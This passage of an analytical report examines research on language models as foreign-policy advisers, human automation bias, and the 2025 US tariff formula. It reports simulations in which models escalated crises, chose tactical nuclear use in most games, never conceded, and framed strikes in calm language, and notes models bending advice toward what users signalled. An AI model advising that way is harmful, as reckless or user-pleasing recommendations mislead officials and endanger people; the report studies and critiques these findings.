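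This shows how accurately a model reproduces a country's behaviour, but not how good its advice is. A model that reproduced every British vote would also reproduce any British mistakes. Another of the researchers' tests is less convincing even as a measure of bias. They took a resolution that had passed, told a model that a single veto had blocked it, and asked who had cast the veto. The answers concentrated on Russia, which the researchers count as bias. But Moscow has cast more vetoes than any other permanent member, so a well-informed person might guess the same.

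### What instructions and settings can change

Elbaum and Panter object that early researchers used models carelessly and then blamed the models for the results. They rebuilt the game by Rivera and colleagues, starting from the neutral situation, with Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to escalate readily because it had little safety training. They then tried two changes that any official could make.

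The first was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. If an option has probability pᵢ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of choosing talks, 25 per cent of choosing sanctions and 5 per cent of choosing a military strike. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The chance of talks rises to 88 per cent, and the chance of a strike falls to about 0.5 per cent. Over 14 days with the same odds each day, the chance of at least one strike would fall from 51 to 6 per cent.

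The second change added a few lines to the instructions. One version summarised research on how escalation happens. The other two asked the model to write down its private thoughts before acting, one about balancing its objectives against the risks and the other about de-escalation. Action scores ranged from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Setting or instruction | Average escalation score | Reduction |
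|---|---|---|
| Original version, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of escalation research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Thoughts on objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, although these had been rare. The reported average of 0.08 per country implies about six attacks in total across the ten runs of the original version.

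Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that a model's aggressiveness depends partly on how people set it up, but countries in every version still became more aggressive over the 14 days. Lowering the temperature helps only if the model's most likely choice is a mild one. In the invented example, if the strike had started at a probability of 70 per cent, the lower temperature would have raised it to 88. CSIS ran its open models at a temperature of 0, and two of them were still the most inclined to use force.

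The scores also measure only escalation, so a country that gave way on every issue would do very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game does not measure whether countries achieved their objectives, so it cannot distinguish better advice from more timid advice.

Telling the model how escalation happens reduced escalation by only 8 per cent, while asking for thoughts on de-escalation reduced it by 57 per cent. The model seems to have responded more to what the user wanted than to the evidence. If so, an instruction to consider ways of showing resolve could well increase escalation, though Elbaum and Panter did not test this. The people who write a ministry's standing instructions for a model may therefore be setting policy, even if the job looks technical.

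### Nuclear crises and student exercises

Tests of newer models have not settled the matter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns.

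At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six out of eight when the scenario had a deadline. Payne's scale gives 125 points for nuclear threats, 450 for tactical nuclear use and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest score in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It never chose all-out war, but it reached that level twice because the game sometimes replaces a move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

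Payne suggests that tuning gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If he is right, a test without a deadline could give a false picture of how a model behaves in a crisis.

The game's rules make some of the results less surprising. The side that escalates more gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. Conceding therefore loses territory, and a model that never concedes may simply be playing well. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the scenarios' other features. But GPT-5.2 mostly held back in the open-ended games, which had the same territorial rules, so those rules cannot explain the change on their own.

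Diplomats often work under time limits, such as Brzezinski's noon deadline for the statement on Chile. None of these experiments tested whether adding "we need an answer by noon" to an ordinary request changes a model's advice, though this would be easy to test.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) used less extreme situations and compared six models with MBA students at American universities who had taken part in four training exercises. Three exercises concerned tensions in the Middle East, between the United States and China, and in the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire. Teams of students represented governments or organisations. In each round they made one economic, one security and one political choice, each from a list of three to six options. The researchers gave the models the same background material and lists.

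In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 per cent (Grok 4.1) and 54 per cent (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Someone picking at random from three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so the second-round results are hard to distinguish from chance.

Solopova and colleagues attribute the fall to growing complexity, but a simpler possible explanation is that the models had less information than the students. The students learned the results of the first round and discussed them before making their next choices. If the researchers used the instructions as printed in the paper, they asked the models for both rounds at once, so the models had to choose their second moves without knowing what had happened after the first.

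Agreement with the MBA students would not prove that the advice was good, because the students are not diplomats and the researchers say they measured similarity, not quality.

Their analysis of the models' explanations is more useful. Stability and de-escalation was the most common theme, at 34 to 38 per cent for every model. Yet all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students also chose more severe actions, so the situations may have called for them. Even so, an official should not assume that a recommendation is moderate because its language is calm. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described a series of tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled but decisive".

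### What the simulations leave out

None of these models faced real consequences. Payne notes that intense fear influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and suggests that models may treat nuclear war more lightly because they reason about it in the abstract. People in war games also know that nobody will die, so the same objection applies to human exercises, though perhaps less strongly.

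The simulations also leave out institutions. A single model represents a whole government, whereas in 1979 the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon disagreed over how to respond to Chile. Any proposal, reckless or good, would have had to get past all three. Institutions can therefore improve a decision or make it worse, and an experiment without them cannot show either effect.

Most importantly, these studies often leave people out of the decision. Models played every country in the games by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues. Solopova and colleagues included students, but the students and the models worked separately. These studies therefore cannot show what happens when an official receives a bad recommendation, since that depends on whether the official follows it.

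For these reasons, the 95 per cent figure is weak evidence of what AI advice would do in a real crisis. The experiments are much better evidence that recommendations are unstable. If changing who supports a customs platform lowers its score by 15 points, the score is unreliable whether or not the situation is realistic. An official who asks only once will not see this variation.

### Testing tasks instead of ranking models

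Pozniak and Sania screened the titles and abstracts of 79,954 papers published between 2018 and April 2026, and found the 12 relevant evaluations, about 0.015 per cent of the total. They used keywords to pick out 1,370 candidates and language models to help classify them. Five of the 12, including the study by Rivera and colleagues, dealt directly with real-world statecraft. The other seven used stand-ins such as the board game *Diplomacy* and the computer game *Civilization*.

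The true number of direct evaluations is probably higher than five. Pozniak and Sania's count omits the CSIS benchmark, which they cite elsewhere in their paper, and Payne's study, which appeared two months before their cut-off date. They also checked 500 of the more than 78,000 papers that the keywords had excluded and found no mistakes. But if that sample was random, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, which would mean about 470 missed evaluations. Even then, relevant work would make up less than 1 per cent of the total. Governments may also have secret evaluations that no public search could find.

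The bounded tasks that Pozniak and Sania would test, instead of ranking models, follow the stages of officials' work.

| Stage | Task | What a test would check |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Mapping the actors and their interests | Omissions, sources, stated uncertainty |
| Analysis | Spotting signs of escalation | Accurate probabilities, false alarms, lost caveats |
| Strategy | Listing policy options | Trade-offs, legality, non-escalatory alternatives |
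| Execution | Reviewing draft wording | Correct citations, ambiguous clauses, obligations |
| Monitoring | Tracking compliance with an agreement | Sources, consistency over time, conflicting evidence |

Each test would have a "task card" describing the situation, the model's job and the part left to a person. The card would also list separately what a computer can score, what an expert needs to judge and what no test can settle.

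In the Chile case, for example, a model would receive the 1979 file without the options paper and draw up its own list of options. Software could check whether every factual claim cites a document in the file. Lawyers could judge whether each option was legal, and former diplomats could judge whether the list covered the main trade-offs and included something milder than sanctions. Nobody would score the model on which option it preferred, because people still disagree about which was best. The model's training text might include the history, so the testers would need to change the names and some of the details.

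Critics may object that any benchmark reduces a political judgement to a technical one, a danger that Pozniak and Sania acknowledge. A long list of lawful options can still rest on an unstated aim. Better tests could also help a government build better tools for coercion or deception. Pozniak and Sania therefore suggest restricting access to the most sensitive tests, which would make their results harder for outsiders to check.

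Testing tasks separately could also miss the effect Chupilkin found, because a list can be complete and still describe some options more favourably than others. A ministry could check for this by running the same task several times, changing one detail each time, such as the deadline, the order of the options or the sponsor. In the Chile test, Pastor's idea of a panel of jurists might come from Britain in one version and Cuba in another. If the model recommended the panel only when Britain proposed it, the official could compare the answers and decide whether the sponsor should matter.

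## How officials respond to machine advice

An official who sees a model's recommendation change with the sponsor's name can discount it. But people don't always check a machine's advice, and they can trust it too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to reliance on the automatic settings by default.

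In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification.

Much of the experimental evidence on machine advice also comes from military tasks. Some of these tasks have a clear right answer, so mistakes are easier to count than in diplomacy.

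### Two errors and how to count them

Automation bias means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can involve acting on wrong advice (an error of commission) or failing to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants.

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question, receives advice and may then change the answer. The researchers control whether the advice is correct, so they can count how often people switch to wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

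The overall rate of switching does not distinguish between these errors. In an invented example, three officials each disagree with a tool on 100 yes-or-no questions. In each case, the tool is right on 60 questions and the official on the other 40.

| | Switched | Followed wrong advice | Refused right advice | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 50 | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 50 |
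| Official B | 50 | 2 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 86 |
| Official C | 100 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 60 |

A and B change their answers equally often, but only B can usually tell good advice from bad. C accepts all the advice, which looks like an extreme case of automation bias, but still gets more answers right than A. If a ministry trained C to be more sceptical without teaching C how to spot errors, C might perform like A.

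How much weight the advice deserves depends on the person as well as the tool. Let a be the probability that the person is right and b the probability that the tool is right. If their errors are independent and they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that the tool is right is

b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)].

An official who is right 70 per cent of the time should normally defer to a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, because the tool will be right in 79 per cent of their disagreements. If the tool is right only half the time, it will be right in just 30 per cent of disagreements, and the official should normally keep their original answer. A ministry rarely knows either probability for a political question, so it can't easily say how much reliance on the tool would be too much.

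### What people know about AI

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

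After participants gave most of their answers, an adviser recommended an answer and they could switch to it. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers also measured each participant's background in AI by combining a short quiz with questions about experience and familiarity.

Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least AI background switched after 20 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and the best informed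 know its limits.

The curve shows how often people switched, which is weak evidence of bias, as the example of officials A and B illustrates. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

People with more AI background tended to trust AI more, yet those with the most background were the least likely to switch from their own answer. People who were skilled at the task also switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched after 18 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

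In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, which teaches all cadets to work with AI tools. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

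When the algorithm's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. These figures are adjusted for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. The paper's unadjusted figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower, apparently because they are the same errors as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

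That way of counting also casts doubt on the paper's aversion rates of 44 per cent for the cadets and 45 per cent for the public. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so there were roughly 1,580 easier rounds with advice. The paper's total is 1,592. If that total covers every easier round with advice, it includes rounds in which people's first answer was already right and they had no reason to switch. Counting those rounds as refusals of right advice would greatly inflate the aversion rate, so the paper's conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias is unreliable.

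The difference between the cadets and the public in following wrong advice is more convincing, but training may not be the cause. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The public also took the test in 2022, before chatbots came into common use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because identifying aircraft doesn't require knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but three years of news about AI errors could still affect how people treat the advice.

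The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. In this experiment, however, the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Officials who look for evidence of testing also need to ask what the tests measured, especially when the evidence comes from the company selling the tool.

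Neither group switched significantly more or less often when the adviser was an algorithm rather than a human. Some of what looks like trust in machines may therefore be ordinary deference to a colleague. Such deference does not require a machine. In the student visa cases, Rubio's memorandum on Khan Suri deferred to another department's assessment.

### A targeting aid and the effect of explanations

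Selecting military targets is a much graver decision than identifying an aircraft from its tail, which involves no moral choice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested this kind of decision with a replica of an AI system that helps to select targets. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments.

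*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), an essay by one of the researchers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the results. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

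Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without testing it, that people will rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. His results are a good reason to stop treating this assumption as fact, though he warns that a single study has clear limits.

The comparison shows a preference for human sources. This preference is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the software was at least as accurate as the officers. A lower approval rate is also not necessarily a worse result, since some of the strikes participants refused might have been mistakes.

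The abstract reports that explanations reduced aversion to machine advice and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But an explanation can make people accept more advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. If explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong advice equally, aversion would fall, but people would also make fewer correct decisions whenever the tool was wrong in most of its disagreements with them. To measure this, researchers would need to include wrong recommendations with plausible explanations.

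Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation bias research which found that the best designs encourage users to check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For a foreign ministry, a link to the cable behind a claim should therefore be more useful than a paragraph on why the claim is credible. Officials need to be especially careful with reasons from a language model, because asking for them can change the recommendation, as happened with DeepSeek's scores for the customs and cyber platforms.

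People may also ignore a tool altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that put participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and recorded what they did. The findings suggested that people do not always consider a tool's data, although most researchers assume they will. An official who weighs advice and rejects it may give the same answer as one who never reads it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in the first answer.

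### Experiments closer to policy

Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University, ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. According to the university's Wilder School, the simulations had three conditions: no AI, AI as a decision aid, and AI with authority to make decisions itself. When the AI had authority over several aspects of the crisis, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. When it was only an aid, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI.

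The second result could mean that participants used the aid well, ignored it, or followed it when it confirmed what they already thought. A ministry that saw its officials behaving normally could not tell which had happened. The hesitation is also hard to judge, because a request for more intelligence can prevent a mistake or waste the time available for a response.

Whyte concludes that familiarity with AI will not by itself remove the hesitation, because people are also unsure who is in command and who is morally responsible. This complicates the hopeful reading of the West Point results, since cadets can learn to check an aircraft's tail, but a course in AI cannot settle who has authority in a crisis if the government has not decided.

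For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how much they would trust various AI systems. In October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of a system the Army might use in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the system's precision, its purpose and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1, so one step equals 0.25.

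| Feature of the system | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence | Carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy | Some human control | −0.09 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |

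The highest number of civilian deaths lowered trust by more than a full step, almost three times the effect of the best precision. Officers disliked full autonomy but did not reject it outright, as their average trust in fully autonomous systems was 0.59. One officer took a firmer view, writing, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". Taken literally, that is algorithm aversion, because no improvement in accuracy would be enough for full trust. The same officer did accept that AI would be a big part of the future.

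The survey described battlefield technology for tasks such as strikes, protection and relaying communications, but Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decision-making. Lushenko argues that the officers' attitudes probably carry over from the battlefield to strategy, and suggests that anyone who disagrees could repeat the survey with questions about deterrence or ending a war. None of the officers received advice, so the study could not show whether they would follow it.

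An exercise at the Carnegie Endowment came closer to the work of a foreign ministry. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, invented a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and asked a group of technology and regional experts to discuss the response. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system, why it made its recommendations, and how its advice compared with that of the human experts at the table.

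The assistant added one more opinion to the discussion, and considering it took time. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions, contrary to the usual claim that it saves time. The delay might be worthwhile if the assistant proposed an option that nobody had considered, as Pastor did with his panel of jurists.

In the Carnegie exercise, one expert raised the opposite possibility, comparing an AI system in the meeting to Henry Kissinger at the table. An analyst might hesitate to contradict an adviser with that reputation, particularly when time is short. The standard experiments cannot detect this pressure because they test people one at a time. The exercise could not measure it either, because it had no comparison group.

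### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from the different people, tasks and measures they used.

| Study | People tested | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identify aircraft, then receive advice | Switching peaked among people with some AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young adults | The same | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
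| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Judge recommended strikes | Less approval for software, until it gave more detail |
| Whyte's simulations | Military and policy professionals | Manage a crisis | Hesitation when AI had authority |
| Lushenko | Senior officers at two US war colleges | Rate descriptions of AI systems | Civilian deaths affected trust most |
| Chivvis and Kavanagh | Technology and regional experts | Discuss a crisis over Taiwan | Participants wanted the system's reasons |

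None of these studies reports separate results for serving diplomats, although Whyte's policy professionals may have included some. Diplomats might be harder to mislead than the people in these samples because they assess sources for a living, or they might be easier to mislead with a well-written brief because their profession values good drafting. The experiments do not show which is more likely.

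The stakes probably explain part of the difference in results. Participants who misidentified an aircraft in a survey lost nothing, while those asked to approve a strike had to imagine killing civilians. The Israeli participants were most reluctant when the expected harm was greatest, which fits earlier research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. If the pattern holds in foreign ministries, officials may question a recommendation to expel an ambassador but accept a routine visa flag without much thought. However, the stakes in all these studies were imaginary, and no participant had to worry about being blamed.

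Experience with a tool can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. A more accurate tool can still be the better choice, even if its user is much less vigilant. If a tool is wrong 20 per cent of the time and its user catches half the errors, 10 per cent of the final answers are wrong. If a better tool is wrong 4 per cent of the time and its user catches only one error in eight, 3.5 per cent are wrong. But one of the remaining errors may be very serious, and the user may no longer be looking for it.

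Short experiments are unlikely to reproduce this loss of attention or the pressure of a heavy caseload. In Shereshevsky's example of how volume could increase, a human process finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. Someone reviewing 50 recommendations in an eight-hour day would have less than ten minutes for each. Consular officers who interview dozens of applicants a day already work at that pace. People who reject a machine's advice after careful thought in an experiment might accept the same advice near the end of a long shift.

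Officials may also follow a machine's advice because their employer tells them to. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could order its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training individuals to resist automation bias would not prevent the resulting mistakes, because they would come from the organisation's policy. If the Home Office did encourage officials to rely on the streaming tool's ratings, as the claimants in the British visa case alleged, an officer who followed a red rating might have been obeying a manager, whatever the officer thought of the software.

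### When advice looks like information

People can reject advice only if they recognise it as advice. Participants in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they received an adviser's recommendation, and they knew it was a recommendation. A minister who reads a summary usually has not formed a view beforehand and may not realise that the summary favours one conclusion.

In the hypothetical case of the unreliable contact, the assistant never advised the minister to worry about a cabinet split. Even a minister highly suspicious of machine recommendations could believe the line in the weekly summary, because it looked like a report from the embassy. The cadets were skilled at resisting wrong advice, but they could check the algorithm's answer against a picture. Their skill would be of little use to a minister who could not see what the summary had left out.

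Experiments in which participants answer first and then receive advice cannot easily measure this kind of influence. Kahn and colleagues say that theirs could not test for errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation. The results on aversion therefore offer little reassurance about summaries, since an official could reject every recommendation from a model and still rely heavily on the facts it selected.

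A ministry could test summaries on three separate groups of officials. The first would read the original cables, the second an accurate summary, and the third the same summary without the description of the source. Each official would estimate the chance of a cabinet split and say what the ministry should do. In the made-up example of the unreliable contact, the right estimate was about 10 per cent. If the third group's average was 50 per cent and the other two groups stayed near 10, the missing description would account for the difference. The test would work even if the officials did not notice that the summary had influenced them.

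## How human choices drop out of view

A minister who reads a summary cannot see what somebody left out of it. Scholars of government and technology claim more broadly that a score, category or summary can hide the choices behind it even when nobody tries to keep them secret.

According to this argument, people first choose what to count, which data to use, where to set the threshold and what to ask. A tool then turns those choices into one output, such as a probability, a rank or a paragraph. An official cites the output in a memo as a finding. Colleagues then discuss how to respond to the finding and have little reason to revisit the choices behind it.

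Abstraction replaces particular people, sources and choices with a score, category or summary. The one-page list of nineteen sanctions against Chile was also an abstraction. No government could work without abstractions, but they cause trouble when readers forget that somebody made them.

In *Death by Data*, an article on targeted killing, Fitzgerald (2025) repeats an example from the scholar Kenneth Werbin. Intelligence agencies let their analysts tag people on an internal platform. An analyst who tags somebody a "security risk" is making a judgement, but once software counts the tags, that judgement becomes part of a total, reported as the number of analysts who have confirmed the risk. Some of those analysts may only have copied the first tag.

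Slavina (2025) points out in *AI as a Political Artefact* that before an official opens a decision-support system, its designers have already picked the training data, decided how many false alarms and misses are acceptable, and given some variables priority over others. Slavina borrows an example from another scholar, Lucas Introna, of a cash machine that works only for customers who can see the screen, read it and remember a PIN. Its designers can exclude other people through routine and neglect, without meaning to.

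### The tariff formula of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He displayed a board with a percentage for each country, under the heading "Tariffs Charged to the U.S.A. Including Currency Manipulation and Trade Barriers". Officials had calculated the percentages from trade balances, although the figures looked like measurements of what other governments were doing. Trump had ordered a study of those practices in February, covering foreign tariffs, taxes, currency manipulation and other barriers, according to Treasury & Risk's *This Is the Formula Trump’s Team Used to Calculate Tariffs* (2025).

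The method appeared in a short statement, the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*. The formula, which RegFollower reprints, is

Δτᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / (ε φ mᵢ),

where Δτᵢ is the increase in the tariff on country i, xᵢ is US exports to that country and mᵢ is US imports from it. The parameter φ is the share of a tariff that passes into import prices, and ε is the percentage change in imports when their price rises by 1 per cent.

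A tariff increase of Δτ raises import prices by φΔτ, which changes imports by εφΔτm. Officials wanted the new level of imports to equal exports, so they set m + εφΔτm = x and solved for Δτ.

They set φ at 0.25 and ε at 4. The statement defines ε as negative, because people buy less when prices rise, so the second value must mean −4. (With a positive 4, the formula would give a negative tariff to every country with which the United States has a deficit.) Multiplying −4 by 0.25 gives −1, and the two parameters vanish:

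Δτᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / (−mᵢ) = (mᵢ − xᵢ) / mᵢ.

The tariff calculation starts by dividing the US trade deficit with a partner by US imports from that partner. Confino (2025), in *Trump’s tariff numbers appear to have been calculated through a simple math*, works through the figures for the European Union. The deficit was $235.6 billion and imports were $605.8 billion, which gives 0.389, or 39 per cent. Officials then halved this and rounded it up to a tariff of 20 per cent.

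### The choices inside the formula

The most important choice was to blame trade deficits on foreign barriers. The Office of the United States Trade Representative argued that calculating the effect of tens of thousands of tariffs, taxes and regulations in each country was "complex, if not impossible", and that the deficit could serve as a proxy for all of them. The calculation is difficult, and a single rule at least treats countries alike.

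But a trade deficit can have nothing to do with trade barriers. Grossman and Sykes (2026), in *An economic perspective on the ‘reciprocal tariffs’*, note that most people run a deficit with their grocer and a surplus with their employer, and nobody thinks either relationship unfair. They give the EU's average tariff as 5.1 per cent, far below the 39 per cent from the formula. Brazil's average tariff is 11.2 per cent, more than twice the EU's. But the United States has had a goods surplus with Brazil every year since 2007, so Brazil received only the minimum tariff of 10 per cent, half the rate set for the EU.

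The parameters were also choices, though they disappear from the final arithmetic. In *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), economists at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, explain that officials mistakenly took φ's value of 0.25 from research on *retail* prices, whereas the formula requires the effect of tariffs on *import* prices. The study officials cited found that tariffs pass almost fully into import prices, which would make φ about 0.945.

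The officials acknowledged recent evidence that ε is near 2 in the long run but chose 4 "to be conservative". A value of 2 would have doubled the formula's result for every country with which the United States has a deficit, so choosing 4 kept many tariffs lower. The table applies each combination of values to the EU.

| Size of ε | φ | Result of the formula | After halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (official) | 0.25 (official) | 39% | 19%, rounded up to 20% |
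| 2 | 0.25 | 78% | 39% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 10% | 5%, raised to the 10% minimum |
| 2 | 0.945 | 21% | 10% |

The same trade data could have produced an EU tariff anywhere from 10 to 39 per cent. Correcting φ alone would have left only 12 countries and territories above the minimum, according to AEI's figures.

The choice of data also affected the rates. Officials counted trade in goods but left out services, which the United States exports in large amounts, and they used data from 2024 alone. The National Taxpayers Union's *How to Recalculate the Reciprocal Tariffs* reports that several countries' rates change considerably when an average for 2020 to 2024 is used instead. Iraq's rate was high because it sells so much oil to the United States. But oil was exempt, so the tariff fell on Iraq's other exports, which contributed little to the deficit.

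Halving the result had no basis in the formula. Under the officials' own assumptions, a tariff of 19.4 per cent would reduce imports from the EU by about $118 billion and leave half the deficit in place, although they had designed the calculation to eliminate it. The 10 per cent minimum was not derived from the formula either. The National Taxpayers Union counts 107 countries that would have had a zero tariff without it, so the formula did not set their tariffs.

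Tax Foundation also notes that the published statement gives a formula for the tariff that would balance trade with a country, but the White House presented the result as what that country was charging the United States.

### Who wrote the formula?

Officials had worked on tariff rates for individual countries for weeks after the inauguration, according to The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump’s whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025). Raw Story's *Trump personally chose the 'mocked formula' used to determine tariffs* cites the Post's report that Trump made the final choice of formula himself.

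It is much less clear who proposed the formula. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended it by pointing to the Council of Economic Advisers, according to Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025). The council's chairman, Stephen Miran, attributed it to "someone else in the administration". Kevin Hassett, another economic adviser, pointed to the Trade Representative, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied any involvement. AEI's *Trump’s Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong*, which collects these statements, concludes that nobody in the White House wanted to admit to it. A 2026 book by two *New York Times* reporters describes Trump working out the rates with his adviser Peter Navarro and then blaming Navarro for them, according to Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'*.

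Some commentators suspected that the tariff formula came from a chatbot. Fortune's *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols* (2025) called this the best guess so far, because several chatbots gave a similar formula when people asked for an easy way to set tariffs. This isn't proof, since the question that journalists at The Verge put to the chatbots, as quoted by Dawn, already included "the goal of driving bilateral trade deficits to zero". Dividing the deficit by imports is the obvious answer given that goal, and an official would reach it as easily as a chatbot. The tariffs are an example of data-driven policy, but nobody has shown that AI had any part in them.

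The tariffs also only partly support the argument about hidden choices. The heading on the board presented a choice as a measurement, but reporters had worked out the division by the next day, and economists found the error in φ the day after that. These findings did not lead to a correction. Within a week Trump raised the rate for China from 34 to 84 per cent, and a day later to 125 per cent, without any new formula. Other governments negotiated over their own rates, so numbers that few economists would defend still served as starting points for bargaining.

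The US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on 20 February 2026. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), it held by six votes to three that the emergency law Trump had used does not authorise tariffs. The case concerned his power to impose them, not how officials had calculated them.

Trump replaced them with a 10 per cent tariff under another law. In May the US trade court ruled that this tariff was also unlawful, but limited relief to two importers and the state of Washington, according to the National Law Review's *US Tariff Update* (2026). *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds, American importers are one* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the refunds due at $166 billion, which includes refunds of separate emergency tariffs linked to drug trafficking. The government had repaid more than $115 billion by August. In November, lawyers for the remaining importers were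 still asking the court to make refunds automatic.

### Grading hamlets in Vietnam

Anyone with public trade figures could repeat the tariff calculation, but outsiders could not check the scores that American officials relied on during the Vietnam War. In 1966 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wanted a better measure of "pacification", the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. The result was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in January 1967. Thomas Thayer, who led the Pentagon's statistical analysis of the war, describes it in *War Without Fronts* (1985).

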